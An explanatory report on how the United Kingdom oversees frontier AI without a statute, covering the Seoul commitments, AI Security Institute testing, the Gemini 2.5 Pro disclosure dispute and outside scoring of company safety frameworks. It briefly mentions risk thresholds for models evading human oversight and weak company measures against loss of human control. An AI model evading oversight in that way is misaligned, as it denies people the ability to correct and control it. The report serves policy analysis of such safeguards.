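# How the United Kingdom Oversees Frontier AI Without a Statute: The Seoul Commitments and AI Security Institute Testing

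## What the United Kingdom expects of frontier AI developers, and on what authority

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best-known developers. The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at such models, but its ministers expect the companies that make them to assess severe risks, let a government research body test new models before release, and be open about what they learn. Some companies have agreed to parts of this. The government cannot make the others do the same, or hold any company to what it agreed.

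The UK government defines "frontier AI" loosely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the body that now tests models for the UK, calls the term contested and uses it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. The paper also covers narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one specific task, where such a system could do great harm. A loose definition causes few problems while oversight is voluntary, because the government can ask about any model that worries it. An Act of Parliament would need a more precise definition, because companies must know whether a duty covers them before they can fairly be punished for breaching it.

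### What happens when a company does not comply

If a statute required outside testing of powerful new AI models before their release in Britain, a developer that released one without it would be breaking the law. A regulator could demand documents, impose a fine and, if Parliament had given it the power, block the release. The courts would settle disputes about what the duty meant. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the end of November 2026, takes this approach to cyber security. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises fines for those who cut corners.

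A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes, usually in public and often alongside its competitors. If the missing test breached only such a promise, the company would owe no fine. Consumer law might penalise a company for misleading customers about its safety practices, but not for skipping the test, and the untested model would stay on sale. Without an Act, the government can do little more than complain or tell the public. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, in a statement that Wired-Gov republished.

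Ministerial statements bind companies even less, because the company need not have agreed to anything. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI safety before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. His office reported that he had "asked" AI companies to be transparent and responsible. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript posted by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026), shows the Prime Minister offering the principles as the start of a conversation. A developer that ignored them would not be breaking the law or a commitment it had made.

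Promises and statements get part of their force from the chance that a statute will follow. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has left legislation open without committing to it. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Neither remark gives a date, and a company deciding how far to cooperate has to guess how seriously to take them.

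### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

The arrangement grew out of a small team that became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers announced it in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to build expertise on advanced AI within government. Later that year Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said the leading AI companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems.

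On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Countries at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The government turned the Taskforce's research team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

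Accounts differ on what companies agreed to at Bletchley. In 2024 the Commons committee described an agreement that developers would submit new models to the Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had been more cautious in the Institute's founding paper, which said that companies had pledged access to the Taskforce and that the government "will seek" the same for the Institute, its successor. On that wording, the government had yet to secure access for the Institute. The same paper acknowledged that the Institute's research and evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems.

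Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the two governments published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), in which companies promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks.

On 14 February 2025, Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the Institute would take its present name, the AI Security Institute (Kyle, 2025). Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he explained that its work concerned dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

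The name change narrowed the Institute's stated remit somewhat and gave it no new powers over companies. Kyle presented the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had, which is only partly right. Three of the four areas that the founding paper listed for early evaluations fit the name: uses that help malicious actors, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The fourth, "societal impacts", fits less well because it included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

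### A research body inside government

The founding paper based its case for a state testing body on two observations. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Also, some tests, such as judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, require secret information that governments do not share with private firms.

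The AI Security Institute has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, according to its *About* page. Several of its senior scientists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests models before and after release, studies safeguards and control methods, advises ministers, and gives grants to outside researchers. The government added £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and the development of technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

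The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, as its founders made clear. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the Institute would not declare any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Models do not pass or fail its evaluations, and the evaluations set no conditions for release. If the Institute finds that a model can carry out a serious cyber-attack, it can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

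The Institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In a June 2026 House of Lords exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the Institute has early access because developers respect it. Both accounts seem fair. Respect has given the Institute access that many governments cannot get, but a developer can withdraw that access without legal justification.

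In October 2025, peers asked whether the government planned to give the Institute binding regulatory functions. The reply, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), described the Institute's commitment to rigorous scientific research into the most serious emerging risks.

Official pages disagree about which department the Institute belongs to. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke the department up. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy and for the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety went to an enlarged culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

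The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, as its GOV.UK entry states. In October 2026 the footer on the Institute's own homepage still named its old department, and the same footer appeared beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the Institute's two directors posted on 30 November. The footer is almost certainly out of date, because the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the Institute in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and Narayan wrote his letter that month from the Cabinet Office's address. The move brought the Institute closer to the Prime Minister but did not change its legal position.

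### The laws that already apply

Several UK laws apply to AI companies, but none requires anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its release, because they regulate personal data, online services, competition and network security instead. Data protection law governs how companies collect and use personal information, including in training data, and allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on search engines and on services where users share content, including AI products that do either, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. The Competition and Markets Authority can investigate mergers and abuses of market power. Cyber security regulations require operators of essential services and some digital firms to protect their networks and report incidents. Data protection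 law comes closest to requiring safety testing, since a company must assess high-risk processing before it begins, but the company does this assessment itself, and it covers the risk to people whose data the company handles, not whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

This gap follows from a policy choice. In April 2026, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the UK believes the "vast majority" of AI systems should face regulation at the point of use. This makes sense for a hiring tool that discriminates, because there is an employer to hold responsible and equality law to apply. It works much less well for a general-purpose model whose most dangerous user may be a criminal no regulator has heard of. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting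 the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that working through existing regulators is adaptable but that many of them lack the necessary resources, powers and technical expertise. It suggests that frontier systems may need a more centralised approach.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators handling some AI harms and no single body coordinating them. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress, so a law based on its recommendations would cover far more than frontier models and might not prioritise testing them before release.

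The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. This also makes enforcement harder, especially for models that anyone can download, but the difficulty is easy to overstate. The Online Safety Act already applies to overseas services with a significant number of British users. Parliament could similarly attach a testing duty to the sale of a model in Britain, although a developer might respond by not selling there.

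The King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of each session of Parliament, lists the bills the government intends to introduce. A select committee is a group of members of Parliament that examines government policy, takes evidence and makes recommendations, which the government need not accept. Ministers once accepted a committee's view that AI needed its own legislation and promised to give the Institute a basis in statute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but they have not introduced the bill.

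In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that, without a statute, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

For now, the UK's expectations of frontier developers come from three sources. Companies made promises at Seoul about how they would manage severe risks. Developers voluntarily give the Institute access to their models. Ministers have stated principles, most recently the Prime Minister's four, which they hope companies and other governments will adopt.

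## What companies promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The Seoul commitments are public and name the companies that made them, so anyone can compare what a company agreed to with what it later does. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an opening passage, eight commitments numbered I to VIII and a few definitions. The commitments are grouped under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, are accountable for doing so, and are suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

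The only promise with a deadline was that each company would publish its framework for severe risks, known as a safety framework, before the next AI summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, which gave signatories just under nine months. OpenAI had already adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before the commitments, as its vice-president Anna Makanju noted in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

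In the opening passage, companies also affirm a list of "current best practices". They will have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find severe threats (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Parts of the list are very loose. Companies promise to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" research on societal risks, and it would be hard to show that any company had failed to do either. The Guardian's *First Companies Sign Up to AI Safety Standards* (2024) reported that critics thought the standards lacked teeth, and described the standards mostly by these weaker items. The numbered commitments go further, and one is a promise not to build or release a model at all in some cases.

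### Who signed

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, ministers added more companies to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), these were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

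That brought the number of companies that had signed to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, still gave that number in December 2025. Eleven of the companies are American, three are Chinese, two are South Korean, two are Emirati, one is Canadian (Cohere) and one is French (Mistral).

The most important companies that did not sign are Chinese. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's grading of nine developers, lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, as non-signatories. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the 20 signatories either. MLex names Alibaba as a backer of two companies that did sign, MiniMax and Zhipu. Chinese developers have also made domestic commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strongly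 similar to the Seoul text. Those commitments also cover red-teaming and transparency about what models can do.

The commitments apply only to a company's frontier models, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose best model trails the leaders could therefore argue that it has nothing to assess, and the text does not say who decides. A specialised biology model falls outside the definition however dangerous it is, although the UK government's own, looser usage would cover it.

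### Managing severe risks: commitments I to V

Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks across its life. They promise without qualification to do this before deployment, but before and during training they promise it only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that an early assessment is unnecessary. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it unfortunate that the text had nothing on internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models, perhaps to develop more AI. The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" could cover internal use, but a company is free to read it more narrowly.

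Companies also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate", but this does not oblige them to commission any. The best-practice list includes external red-teaming, but each company chooses the testers and decides how much time and access they get.

Commitment II is about thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It does not specify who decides what is intolerable. The law firm Freshfields took it to be the company, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (Freshfields, 2024), and this must be right, because the company writes the framework that contains the thresholds. "Trusted actors" should have some input, including home governments "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give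 specific examples of intolerable risk. According to a note in the definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note does not specify who should be able to do this.

Thresholds should also align with international agreements that a company's home government has joined. For biological weapons, the obvious agreement is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which binds states and does not limit how capable an AI model may be.

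On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop their own shared thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the examples of models helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models evading human oversight. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the level at which a risk became severe. The companies' commitments do not depend on governments finishing their thresholds.

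In commitment III, companies promise to explain how they will find and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights. The security clause covers only unreleased weights. Some signatories, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, have published weights for anyone to download, and developers can no longer secure weights after publishing them.

Commitment IV is the strongest. Companies promise to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing or deploying it only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk that low, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. This last promise is not qualified by "as appropriate", and it makes no exception for a company whose rival has already released something equally dangerous. Commitment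 V adds a promise to keep investing in this work and to take account of new standards and research.

Under commitment IV, the company both sets the threshold and judges whether its model is under it. This is a problem because a careless developer can keep its word by setting a threshold so high that it may never have to stop, while a cautious one with a low threshold may have to stop early. Thresholds also do not have to be comparable between companies. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the press release, welcomed the commitments but wanted thresholds to be "interoperable".

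A company can also change its threshold later, because the opening passage allows approaches to "evolve" if the company announces the change and gives its reasons. This is defensible because methods for measuring these risks were immature in 2024, and a fixed limit might have been badly chosen. But the provision also lets a company relax a limit just as its models approach it. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

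The *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* post called the position of the thresholds and the adequacy of the mitigations "absolutely crucial", but conceded that both are hard to write commitments about.

### Accountability and openness: commitments VI to VIII

In Commitment VI, the only one under the accountability heading, signatories promise to keep the first five commitments by setting up internal governance, assigning roles and providing enough resources, but they do not promise an outside audit.

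In Commitment VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information where the harm from disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether this proportionality test also applies to information that would increase risk, but either way the company makes the judgement. Companies should still share the more sensitive details with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

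How much this yields depends on what a company regards as sensitive. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed things a company could disclose before it trains a large model:

- the dates of the training run and the computing power it will use
- the kinds of data involved, including any biological sequences
- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a threshold
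- its plans for monitoring risk during training
- the location and energy source of the computers, and the security around them
- who will evaluate the model, and how many weeks they will have

Belfield argued that disclosure would take little effort, since companies already hold all of this information. He accepted that some of it is commercially sensitive, because training dates and computing power give competitors clues about costs and release plans. He suggested splitting some of the information, so that a company could, for example, state publicly that its security was good enough and give the details only to its home government. The proposals are sensible, but the Seoul text does not specifically mention any of the items, so a company could keep all of them secret and claim to have weighed the benefit to society and found it too small.

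In commitment VIII, companies promised to explain "how, if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company that involves none of these groups can keep the commitment by saying so. The commitment still gives companies some reason to involve them, since few would want to admit that they don't.

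### What "home governments" means for Britain

The Seoul text does not mention the AI Security Institute or promise any government access to models before release. It gives a special role to home governments, which it defines as the governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and most other leading developers, that is the US government. The government of South Korea, the summit's co-host, is the home government of Naver and Samsung.

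No British company is on the list, unless Google DeepMind, which is based in London, counts separately from Google. The UK government's press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as one signatory, and AGORA's copy lists only "Google", so DeepMind's home government is probably the American one too.

An American company can therefore share its most sensitive findings with the American government, tell the British government nothing, and still comply with the text. But it could also treat the AI Security Institute as one of the "trusted actors", which are not limited to home governments, or as one of the independent evaluators mentioned in commitment I. That commitment also mentions other bodies that a home government considers appropriate, which could include the Institute if the American government wanted it to.

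Ministers cited the Institute when they defended the commitments. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the lack of transparency about companies' training data. Donelan replied, according to the Guardian, that this transparency was unnecessary because safety institutes had enough access to examine the finished model for risks. This was a weak defence of the Seoul text, since the access she meant came from the separate understanding at Bletchley, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described.

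Several signatories have since made further voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted those principles after a meeting that King Charles III called.

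### A model that reaches its threshold for biological weapons

Suppose an American developer's framework sets a threshold at a model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the developer's own tests before release show that its new model has reached that threshold. METR found that most published frameworks describe dangerous capabilities of this general kind and compare them with test results.

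| Step | What the Seoul text requires | What the developer decides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A risk assessment before release | Which tests to run, and which results count as reaching the threshold | Whether the published framework contains a threshold, with reasons and examples |
| Safeguards | Measures to keep the risk within the threshold | Which measures to use, and whether they are strong enough | How well the safeguards resist attack, once the model is on sale |
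| Release | No release unless the developer assesses the remaining risk as below the threshold | Whether the remaining risk is low enough | Whether the model is on sale |
| Disclosure | A public account of how the developer carried out its commitments, with exceptions | What to withhold, and whether to tell a government | What the developer chose to publish |

The developer can still release a model that reaches the threshold if, after adding safeguards, it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that blocks them, and tighten security around the weights.

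Judging whether safeguards keep a model below a threshold is harder than it appears from the text of the commitments. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities or by an estimate of the risk. A filter does not remove capabilities, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it however good the filter is. The developer then has to decide separately whether its safeguards are adequate, and the text has no measure for this. Safeguards could bring a model back under a risk threshold, such as a given chance of a mass-casualty attack, but the developer would need to estimate that chance, and outsiders would struggle to reproduce the estimate.

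If no safeguards are good enough, the developer must not release the model or develop it further, but it does not have to delete the model or inform anyone by a particular date. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

An outsider would have even less evidence if the developer had concluded that the model did not reach the threshold. A responsible company should keep detailed test results about pathogens private, and commitment VII allows it to. The public might see only a one-sentence report that the model was below the threshold, and could not tell whether the test was sound. Testing the released model would not show whether the developer was right, because safeguards that make the model refuse also hide what it could do without them. An evaluator would need a version without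 those safeguards, and probably the developer's test data, but the Seoul text does not entitle anyone to either.

### The criticism that companies mark their own work

Critics raised this problem in the week of the summit. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the AI company Luminance, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the big developers "can't be expected to mark their own homework". She wanted to bring smaller AI companies into the discussion, but that would still leave the industry assessing itself. In the Guardian, Bennett welcomed the promises, including those from Chinese and Emirati companies, but objected to companies deciding what is dangerous and then choosing what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could set the limits on behalf of the people affected.

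In the same Computer Weekly article, her colleague Matt Davies compared AI with medicines. Drug companies contribute to safety testing, but a regulator can keep their products off the market, and Davies said governments had taken such powers without waiting for an evidence base. He thought ministers should secure similar powers over AI before negotiating standards, because a company can walk away from a voluntary scheme. If ministers waited, the industry would largely have set the rules by the time governments had the power to change them.

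Some critics of the commitments did not want a law either. Jamie Moles of the cyber security company ExtraHop was unimpressed by the commitments and pointed out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks. But he did not trust politicians to regulate problems they did not fully understand, and instead wanted company leaders to state publicly and specifically what they would do.

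The government replied that a lighter touch had brought in companies from countries less willing to bind their national champions. The Guardian also understood that an American-led effort would have struggled to look neutral enough to attract Chinese and Emirati support. The list of signatories gives the government's argument some support. China did not join the governments' statement on shared thresholds, as Freshfields noted, but Zhipu signed the companies' text alongside OpenAI and Google, and two more Chinese developers signed later. Zhipu would probably not have signed a text that required testing by a British government body, and some of the American companies might not have either.

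This argument supports starting with a flexible text more than it supports stopping there. Several of the people who praised the commitments in the UK government's press release expected more to follow. Yoshua Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

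The wide membership also matters less if signatories do little. METR listed 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, and none was Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign, even though signatories could set their own thresholds.

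## How signatories have kept the Seoul commitments

Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the deadline makes this the easiest commitment to check. In March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, though xAI's was still a draft. Twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then had therefore published something around the deadline, although one or two may have been slightly late.

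In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of these documents, still had the same twelve companies. It named six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are harder to classify, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

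A more recent check by the Future of Life Institute, which ran up to 3 June 2026, covered only seven of the signatories. It found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework two years after signing. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has also signed the EU code, whose signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. That would not satisfy the Seoul text, which asks for publication.

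Some of the published frameworks also leave out the promise in commitment IV to stop if safeguards are not good enough. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's had neither and dealt mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

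### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

On 25 March 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro and let anyone use it for free, but published nothing about its safety testing. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes what happened next. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, because the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the AI Security Institute had taken part.

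Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. It did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a longer report appeared in late June. PauseAI found that none of the later reports named the testers or stated whether any government was involved.

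An MP asked ministers in July whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. TIME reported that they included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The online version, PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 names, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety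 reports, and name the governments and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson thus answered the question that Google had avoided in April, but did not say when the testing took place. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the Institute only after the March release.

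The letter's case that Google breached commitment I is weak, and PauseAI itself alleges only a breach of its "spirit" in its background paper. The commitment requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and no one has shown otherwise. The commitment sets no deadline for publishing the assessment, and companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The parliamentarians were right that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever Google calls it, but deploying it would breach the commitment only if Google had not assessed its risks first.

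Google's critics had a better case on commitment VIII, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess their models' risks. For almost five months, Google did not publicly say whether the British government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when a journalist asked. Google was probably in breach of the commitment until August. It could fairly reply that the commitment has no deadline and calls for a general account of how the company works with outsiders, not a report on every model. But a company that promises to explain whether governments are involved should at least answer when asked.

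The Institute received the model late, but this did not break the Seoul commitments, because they do not promise governments access before release. This is the most worrying part of the episode for safety.

Other signatories have also published little about particular models. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, Nolan reported, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That claim fits the Seoul definition, since OpenAI already had stronger models.

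xAI has less of an excuse. It released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, pointed out. They also noted that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests.

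### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governance. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it.

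The median score was 18%. The table lists the scores alongside METR's findings on halting and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks. A dash means the Institute did not grade the company.

| Company | Conditions for halting deployment, 2025 | Conditions for halting development, 2025 | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- |
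| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% | – |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 18% | – |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | 16% | – |
| Magic | No | Yes | 11% | – |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% | – |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% | – |

The companies did worst on some of what the Seoul text treats as central. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Nine of the twelve scored zero on having a process for finding previously unidentified risks. The median score for measures against loss of human control was 6%. The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, and ten scored at least 50% on this.

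The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, and they acknowledged that AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop these practices. But a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%. Much of the gap is therefore a matter of choice, especially in governance, where companies could copy risk committees and audits from banks.

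The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company could outscore a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

SaferAI's ratings don't clearly show whether frameworks are getting better or worse. In July 2025 SaferAI rated no company above "weak", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than they had in October 2024, according to TIME. But the first round counted all of a company's public documents, including its research, while the 2025 round assessed only the frameworks, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). This change of method could explain much of the drop in scores.

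The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence but had its own panel of experts grade the companies, and each expert decided which criteria mattered most. Both assessments found that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks, but because they share so much evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would provide. The panel gave Zhipu a D- and Mistral an F. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the commitments, also received a D-, so signing made little difference to the grade of a company that published nothing.

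### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Some companies had loosened their frameworks before 2026. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 replaced that example with a reference to "historical rates", which is harder to measure. Stelling and colleagues also found that the new version let the company justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. In its August 2025 version, xAI often changed "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

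Anthropic's change attracted the most attention. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many later frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy required certain safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

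Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described its replacement as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The new version has an appendix on competitors and adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review those reports. By 8 July, Anthropic had updated the policy to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

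The old promise was less firm than it sounded. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. The employee who led the revision defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee also conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

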